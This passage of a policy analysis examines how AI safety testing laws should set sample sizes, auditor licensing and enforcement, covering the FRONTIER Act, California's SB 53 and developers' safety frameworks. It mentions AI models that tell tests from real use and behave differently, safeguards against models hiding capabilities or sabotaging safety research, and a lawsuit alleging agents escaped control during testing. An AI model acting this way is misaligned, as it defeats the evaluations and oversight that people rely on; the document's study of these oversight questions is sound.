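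Both numbers assume that the model is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was at the prepared milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test can't check this assumption. It could be wrong if a model learns from an early failure or finds a route that skips a milestone.

In trials with human volunteers, the sample consists of people. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 novices succeeded with a model's help and 15 of 100 succeeded without it. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11, so the model might increase the success rate by as little as four points or as much as 26.

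### Claims and the samples they need

The figures below use 95% confidence and assume independent trials and a perfect grader. The comparisons between two groups also assume an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference.

| Claim | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| The model gives harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 10 prompts | 29 prompts with no failures |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 prompts with no failures |
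| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 prompts with no failures |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 prompts with no failures |
| An attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success | About 300,000 prompts with no failures |
| At least 90% of replies are acceptable | About 916 passes in 1,000 prompts |
| A new model fails half as often as one that fails on 1% of prompts | 3,679 prompts for each model |
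| The model can carry out a particular attack | One verified success |
| The model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 4 attempts, with the same tools and budget | 11 attempts with no successes |
| The model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, with the same tools and budget | 299 attempts with no successes |
| Help from the model doubles novices' success rate from 15% to 30% | About 93 people in each group |

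A single number in a statute can't work for both refusal tests and capability tests. If the law required 1,000 runs of every test, a developer could complete a refusal test cheaply, and a result with no failures would show a failure rate below 0.3%. But 1,000 attempts at AISI's simulated attack could use 100 billion tokens, and a laboratory trial would need 1,000 volunteers. If the law required only ten runs, the simulated attack would be affordable, but a model that gave harmful replies to a quarter of all prompts could pass a refusal test with no failures.

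Testers can stop a capability test at the first success if they only want to know whether the model can do the task. In a refusal test, one harmful reply shows that the safeguards can fail, but testers have to continue to learn how often they fail.

A statute could specify what a developer must show instead of how many prompts it must use. For example, it might require a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its model gives harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts in each harm category. The developer would then need at least 2,995 prompts per category, and more if any of them produced a harmful reply. The statute would also have to define an independent prompt, because otherwise a developer could use 2,995 slight variations of one question.

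## Who should fix the details: the statute, the regulator, a standards body or the auditor?

A legislature that wants a test of 3,000 prompts can write that number into the statute, leave it to a regulator, refer to a technical standard or let each auditor decide. A number in a statute binds every developer but is hard to change. An auditor can adapt its methods to each model, but two auditors may run very different tests. The best choice depends on which detail is being fixed, because a sample size can stay the same for decades while a good set of questions may be useless within a year.

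### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of precise rules and open-ended standards. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to work out what to require, while standards cost more to apply because the people who must obey them have to predict what an official or a court will decide. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the law has to be applied.

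Suppose it costs $2 million to work out a good minimum number of prompts for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Without that number, each review of a model costs an extra $200,000 because the developer and the regulator have to argue about the sample. Setting the number would then recover its cost after ten reviews. CSIS counted only three models above the American threshold in May 2026, so the number might be out of date before the tenth review. China had 401 registered generative models by June 2025, enough to recover the cost forty times. This may partly explain why China set numbers and the EU, whose drafters expected 5 to 15 companies, did not.

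In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start with broad principles, under close supervision by a regulator, and move towards specific rules as developers and officials learn which practices work. They also want governments to build up the regulator's expertise urgently. Without that expertise, a developer could satisfy a broad principle with a weak test and nobody would notice.

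Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned whether existing US federal agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI.

### Crash tests and emissions tests

Car safety law shows the strengths of a fixed test. The main US standard for frontal crashes includes a test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the forces on the crash-test dummies must stay below fixed limits. Manufacturers know the limits before they design a car, and anyone with a barrier and the right dummies can repeat the test. The car also cannot perform better just because it is being tested.

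But manufacturers design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, added a crash in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating. The institute started rating the passenger's side the following year, without waiting for a legislature. Similarly, if an AI model is tested on a fixed set of English questions about one pathogen, its developer could make it safe on those questions but leave it unsafe in other languages or on other pathogens.

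Emissions tests failed in a worse way. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU began to require road tests in 2017.

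AI models can often tell a test from real use, which makes them more like Volkswagen's diesel cars than like cars in a crash test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to cheat on emissions tests, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it.

This is a good argument against publishing the test questions, but not against fixing their number. Volkswagen's software detected the official test drive by its known pattern, and knowing how many cars the regulator would test wouldn't have helped the company cheat. A law can set a public sample size and pass mark while the tester keeps the questions secret and replaces them often. Secret questions can still look like a test, so testers would also need prompts that resemble real use, just as the EU needed road tests.

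Fixed questions also go out of date quickly. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 answered 39% correctly and specialists answered 65%. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the most strictly checked part of the set. If a statute of early 2024 had made expert-level performance on GPQA its danger threshold, new models could have passed it before the first developer had to comply. Every later frontier model would have counted as dangerous, so the test would no longer have distinguished between them.

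The arithmetic of sample sizes doesn't change in this way. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence will still take 2,995 prompts without a failure in 2036, whatever the models can do by then.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) splits the decisions between Congress, a regulator and private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, has three tiers:

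| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | A published framework and a yearly compliance audit |
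| Very large | The same test, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A developer has to meet both financial thresholds to count as very large, so a company that spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would need only the compliance audit, however capable its models were.

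The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own framework. The auditor has the right to access "systems" as well as documents, so it has a better argument that it may prompt the model. The regulator would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. If these required every framework to specify sample sizes, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had used them.

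For very large developers, the bill sets up a longer process:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues regulations on IVOs. They must include "minimum requirements for assessments", but the bill doesn't list any. A minimum number of prompts could go here.

2. An organisation that wants a licence submits its own plan. The plan describes the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it would use, how it would keep them up to date, who would do the work and how it would get developers to correct faults.

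3. The Under Secretary grants the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can give advice.

4. The developer hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The assessment covers the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models it uses only internally.

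5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It describes its methods, any limits on its access, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends.

6. The developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report within 30 days of receiving it.

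The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. Other grounds include a loss of independence, a serious departure from the plan, and verifying models that turn out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO that verified such a model can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

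The rule on obsolete methods addresses the exhaustion of benchmarks, because somebody has to keep checking whether the tests still work. But it may be too drastic to use. If only three IVOs exist, revoking one licence could leave a developer without an assessor, so an official might prefer to tolerate an old benchmark for another year. The regulations must also cover "corrective action", which may allow the Under Secretary to order an update before revoking a licence.

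Under this process, one IVO could propose 500 prompts per harm category and another could propose 5,000. The Under Secretary might accept both plans, and a developer could then choose the easier test. Only the minimum requirements would prevent this, so the regulations written in those 180 days may affect the number of prompts more than anything in the bill.

An unfavorable assessment also has limited direct consequences. A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, refuses access or doesn't report, but the bill's list of violations doesn't include rejecting the IVO's recommendations. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

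### When do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO has to apply the bill's test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit very dangerous models.

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the only possible catastrophe is an attack that kills 10,000 people. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the attack would cost $130 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the chance of an attack was below about 15% a year, so a model with a 10% annual chance of killing 10,000 people would pass.

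An Under Secretary would surely reject that result, and the wording leaves some ways to do so. For example, the regulations could count a death in a mass-casualty attack more heavily, or treat "adequate to ensure" as requiring a large safety margin. But another Under Secretary could use the calculation as it stands.

The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. If customers could get most of the benefits from last year's model, the new one might add only $1 billion a year, and the highest acceptable chance of an attack would fall to about 0.8%. The bill refers to the benefits of the model, which suggests the full $20 billion. The smaller figure seems better, because customers would still have the old model if the new one were blocked.

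A third problem is that the test considers only the total risk, not whether there are cheap ways to reduce it. If a model has a 5% yearly chance of causing the attack and a $1 million filter would reduce this to 1%, the model passes without the filter. An IVO could still recommend the filter, but the bill requires corrective actions to be "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation, and it would be hard to argue that the filter is.

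Finally, nobody can measure the chance of an attack precisely, and more prompts wouldn't help. If an IVO's estimates range from 0.01% to 20% a year, its verdict will depend on which assumptions it prefers. Experience won't quickly show which estimate is right either, because a model with a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster will cause none in nine years out of ten. This makes it difficult to revoke an IVO's licence for verifying unsafe models.

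The sponsors had reason to include benefits, because every useful frontier model probably carries some catastrophic risk and a rule that allowed none would amount to a ban. A better version would still weigh risk against benefits, but would also cap the risk and require safeguards that are worth their cost. The Under Secretary might be able to add both by regulation.

### The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft

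The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan released that proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would have made the leading laboratories open up their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

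The sponsors later split up the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft's contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

The two texts treat state laws differently, which affects who could fix the details of a test. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models. By July, according to Trahan's office, the sponsors had narrowed this to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. But the July text would still have stopped states from requiring new disclosures about the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests for those risks. Under that text, New York's regulator could not have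 required developers to publish how many prompts they used to test for biological weapons risks.

That may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. In her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later. If that change stays in the bill, New York could add a disclosure rule on top of the federal one.

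Industry dislikes that result. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel that Keith covered that companies need one consistent set of rules in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, responded to the idea of a three-year block by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Both have a point on testing. Fifty different definitions of an independent prompt would waste a lot of effort, but if a state asks for more prompts, a developer mostly has to run a longer version of the same test.

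Anthropic's draft bill would rely more on the evaluators and the courts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but neither Baker Botts nor CNA mentions a licence, an approved plan or a minimum test. If the draft has none of these, each evaluator would decide how many prompts to use.

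The draft could cover more companies than the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Anthropic's June framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. The company in the earlier example, with $12 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue, would therefore need an outside evaluation of its models. The government would have less power to act on the results, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the Secretary could issue the order under the FRONTIER Act.

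None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, while a Republican remains president. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

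Outside audits have wide support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three panellists Keith quotes expected a comprehensive law within a year.

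### What standards bodies offer

Schruers also argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. He suggested turning to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These bodies have experience writing detailed specifications, but their work on AI so far provides few of the details a model test needs.

In 2023, ISO and its partner IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that certify these management systems. The two standards give auditors something to check and could improve audits of a developer's internal controls. But a company could be certified without an auditor ever prompting its model, and neither standard sets the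 number of prompts needed to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the EU AI Act. It has concentrated on the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, rather than on frontier models. It missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, so a standards body isn't necessarily faster than a regulator.

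The US agency NIST has come closer to the subject with its drafts on benchmark testing and statistics. In 2025 it also published an outline for a standard on AI testing, which it intended to develop and pass to private standards bodies. A regulator could make parts of NIST's voluntary guidance binding, for example by requiring developers to calculate their margins of error as NIST describes.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, would be easier to adopt. It covers what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological risks. A report that follows it explains how the test relates to the threat, how many questions it contained, how the testers graded the answers and elicited the model's abilities, and how uncertain the results are. STREAM sets no minimum number of questions, but readers could see from such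 a report that a test was too small, which they often can't do now.

Another weakness of technical standards is that the companies they regulate often help write them, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did in China. A standards body is therefore better suited to setting the format of a report, which is mainly a technical matter, than the highest acceptable rate of harmful replies. Setting that rate means deciding how much danger the public should bear.

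### How much to trust an auditor

An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of 3,000 refusals from the developer can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the developer left out failures. An auditor who writes the 3,000 prompts and runs them on the model knows that no failures were left out, and so has stronger grounds for reporting the same result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, including its internal use of models. At the fourth level, the auditor can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

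The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, so no company could obey a law that required them now. A law could instead require every audit report to state its level, and let the regulator raise the minimum as methods improve.

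The paper also recommends that auditors follow a standardised process but define their own metrics and criteria, rather than only checking those the company chose. This division is sensible because auditors can adapt the questions to the model and readers can still compare the reports.

### Too few auditors, and too lenient ones

Schruers's objection also applies to the supply of auditors. If there is no accepted method for auditing a frontier developer, it is hard to say who is qualified to do it. A legal duty to audit might then create a market for firms that are good at producing certificates but not necessarily at auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality.

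One response is to delay the duty until auditors exist. The FRONTIER Act does not require an assessment until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to accept work. Congress's audit office would also report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If no applicant gets a licence, the duty never begins, and developers would have little reason to help create an IVO industry.

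Another reply is to combine specialists, since few organisations employ virologists, hackers and accountants all at once. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment as long as it remains responsible for the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar partnerships and an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialities, so that an organisation could qualify to test for biological weapons without expertise in financial controls.

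The FRONTIER Act also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small laboratory might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the protection makes a merely careless IVO unlikely to be held liable in court, so its main incentive to be careful is the possible loss of its licence.

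The worry about lenient assessors is harder to answer. A developer that can choose and pay its assessor will be tempted to hire one that asks easy questions. Fiefia told the panel that Utah's legislators were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest. Anthropic's draft, like the Illinois law, bans payments tied to the result, but an assessor on a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again.

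Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

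The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a developer's governance. Prompt tests are closer to pollution readings, because a regulator could send a few hundred prompts of its own to the model and compare the rate of harmful replies with the assessor's.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their IVO, but the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Regulations under the Act must also cover conflicts of interest and IVOs' funding sources. It is unclear how an IVO could show its independence from the AI industry if nearly all its income came from a handful of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping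 for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### One clause, drafted three ways

An example clause makes the choice between these institutions clearer. The three versions below are invented and concern a refusal test.

The statute could set the number of prompts itself, with a clause such as "Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall test it with at least 3,000 independent prompts in each harm category. The developer shall not release the model if any reply gives usable help."

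A statute could leave the number of prompts to the regulator with a clause such as "The Under Secretary shall set by regulation, and review every year, the minimum number of independent prompts for each harm category and the highest acceptable failure rate, and shall define an independent prompt."

A duty to report could read: "For every test it ran in each harm category, the developer shall publish the number of independent prompts, the number of runs per prompt, the number of harmful replies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate and the grader's estimated error rate."

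Suppose three developers test whether their models will help with biological weapons. Developer A uses ten prompts and gets no harmful replies. Developer B uses 3,000 prompts, all slight variations on 40 questions, and also gets none. Developer C has specialists write 3,000 different prompts and gets one harmful reply.

| | Number in the statute | Number by regulation | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
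| Developer A | Breaks the law | Breaks the law, if the minimum is above ten | May release, but must publish a bound of 26% |
| Developer B | May release, unless a court rejects its idea of "independent" | Fails, if the regulation counts each family of variations as one prompt | May release, and publishes a bound of 0.1% or about 7%, depending on how it counts |
| Developer C | May not release | Passes if the regulation accepts a bound of 0.2%, fails if it requires 0.1% | May release, and publishes a bound of about 0.16% |

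Setting the number in the statute gives the strangest results. It stops the developer with the best test and may let through one whose 3,000 prompts are only as informative as about 40. Even a model that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in the test. Developers would have a strong reason to write easy prompts. They could also repeat the test with new prompts until they passed, because this version doesn't forbid it. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 tests.

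A legislature could repair these faults with more detailed wording, but it would have to foresee them. A regulator can correct the rule after seeing how the first developers respond, and could set different requirements for refusal tests and capability tests. But leaving the details to a regulator requires nothing of developers until the regulation takes effect, and it allows an unsympathetic official to set the minimum at ten prompts. A fallback in the statute, such as 3,000 prompts until the regulator sets another number, would reduce both risks.

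The reporting duty could start at once. With small changes, it also works for capability tests. A developer whose model failed all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack would have to publish that the true success rate could be as high as 26%. But this version bans nothing, so Developer A may release its model after ten prompts if it is willing to accept the embarrassment. Readers might also see a precise-looking bound of 0.1% and conclude that a test was good when its questions were very easy.

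The second and third versions work better together than separately. The statute would contain the reporting duty and the fallback number, and the regulator would set the minimum sample and the acceptable failure rate for each type of test. A standards body could specify the format of the report and how to count near-duplicates. An outside assessor would write the questions and keep them secret, because all three drafts let a developer test its own model with easy questions.

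## How do vague requirements affect compliance and enforcement?

Who bears the risk of vague wording depends on who wrote it. If a legislature requires "state of the art" testing, as the EU has done, the developer risks an official reading the term more strictly than it did. California's SB 53 mostly enforces the promises developers make in their own frameworks. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing, the state bears the risk, because it has to prove that the developer broke a promise that is very hard to break.

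As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer for inadequately testing a frontier model. The evidence comes from the frameworks, a public dispute about the wording of one framework, and a lawsuit California brought under much older laws.

### Why a loose promise is safer

Suppose a developer is choosing between three sentences for its framework:

- "Before each release, we will test the final model with at least 1,000 independent prompts in each harm category."
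- "Before each release, we will test the model adequately in each harm category."
- "We may test the model in each harm category where appropriate."

Suppose the Attorney General learns after a model's release that its developer used only 600 prompts to test for biological weapons risks. If the developer committed to 1,000 in its framework, the test log proves the breach. If it committed to "adequate" testing, the state needs experts to show that 600 was too few, and the developer will hire its own to argue that it was enough. If the framework said only that the developer "may" test, there is no breach to prove. A developer that commits to a specific number, the most useful kind of commitment, is therefore the easiest to penalize, even if it ran the best test.

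The fine alone is too small to explain much caution among developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Several violations would cost more, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them, so falling short in ten harm categories might be one violation or ten. Developers probably worry more about a public lawsuit and about having to keep running a test that no longer works, which also gives them reason to prefer loose wording.

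Developers face some pressure to be specific. New York requires frameworks to describe the developer's methods "in detail", and the EU's AI Office can question a signatory whose framework is too general.

### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The team, from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

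Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The results on testing and outside checks were especially weak:

| What a framework could promise | Results for the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Eight scored 10% or less |
| A measurable limit on safeguard failures, such as a success rate below 1% for attacks | None scored above 10% |
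| A regular schedule for evaluations | Anthropic scored 100% and Naver 90%, but seven scored 10% or less |
| Elicitation that matches what real attackers could do | OpenAI scored 90%, but five scored 0% |
| Outside checks on whether safeguards against misuse are good enough | OpenAI and G42 scored highest, with 25%, and both left the checks optional |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% |

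These scores measure written promises, so a company that tests carefully but writes little about it would score badly. The criteria are deliberately demanding. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of the vagueness.

The study doesn't show that legal liability made the frameworks vague. It covers frameworks that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, when violating one could not yet lead to a fine under that law. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded them in cyberattack tests. The final August 2025 version left the thresholds out. Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so xAI must have either had other reasons for removing them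 or anticipated the law.

A footnote in the study gives a more suggestive example. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Given the incentive, we would expect a company to keep its fuller promises in a different document from its legally required ones. But a shorter document isn't necessarily vaguer, and one company is weak evidence. A better test would compare each developer's framework from before and after January 2026, promise by promise.

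Reports on individual models are also imprecise. The ones Kaur reviewed, some of which predate SB 53, almost never gave exact prompt counts. An Attorney General with only such reports couldn't tell whether a developer had run 1,000 prompts or 600.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best documented dispute over a framework's wording began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune reported it on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

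OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, the week before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53.

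OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. On its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on "proxy evaluations" and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

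Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who had read the documents, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

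The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over the release since then.

If the case went to court and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI would have to show both that high cyber capability alone didn't trigger the safeguards and that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Both questions depend on wording that OpenAI chose. A framework could instead have defined long-range autonomy as, say, completing half of a fixed set of tasks that each take a skilled person a full day. Outsiders with access to the tasks and the model could then have checked whether the model met that definition.

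Ambiguous wording can also make it hard to tell a clarification from an amendment. SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes applied if the safety report narrowed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. They might treat a developer's framework the same way, but a framework isn't a contract, and courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly in the defendant's favour. A legislature could settle this by stating that any ambiguity in a framework counts against the developer. That would give developers a reason to write clearly without requiring the legislature to choose a single number.

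### What an enforcer has to prove

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, the state has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, the usual standard in American civil cases. The table lists what the state must show for each of the main claims, with two other laws for comparison.

| Claim | What the enforcer must show | Who can seek a penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
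| The developer broke its own framework (SB 53) | The framework contained a commitment, and the developer didn't carry it out | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| The developer misled people about catastrophic risk (SB 53) | A statement was materially false or misleading | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| The developer deceived the public (California's Unfair Competition Law) | The business practice was likely to deceive people | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
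| The developer tested a model inadequately (EU AI Act) | It broke Article 55 intentionally or negligently | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

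SB 53 has a defence that covers only statements, which the developer must have made in good faith and which must have been reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that skipped a promised test is still liable even if it honestly believed it had run the test, although that belief may affect the size of the fine.

The defence also encourages vague reporting. Suppose a developer tests ten prompts, gets no harmful replies and claims that its model gives "no significant help" with biological weapons. The state would have to prove that the help was significant, and then that ten prompts were not a reasonable basis for the claim. If the developer had instead claimed a failure rate below 0.1%, a statistician could easily show that ten prompts were too few to support it.

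Members of the public can't sue a developer under SB 53 for poor testing. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act allows private lawsuits only by whistleblowers, meaning employees whom a developer punishes for reporting risks. These employees may matter more to enforcement than the size of the fine, since they are most likely to know that a test in the framework never took place.

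Enforcement also requires staff who understand the tests. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice.

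Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, even though it knew the environment was flawed and was breaking its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

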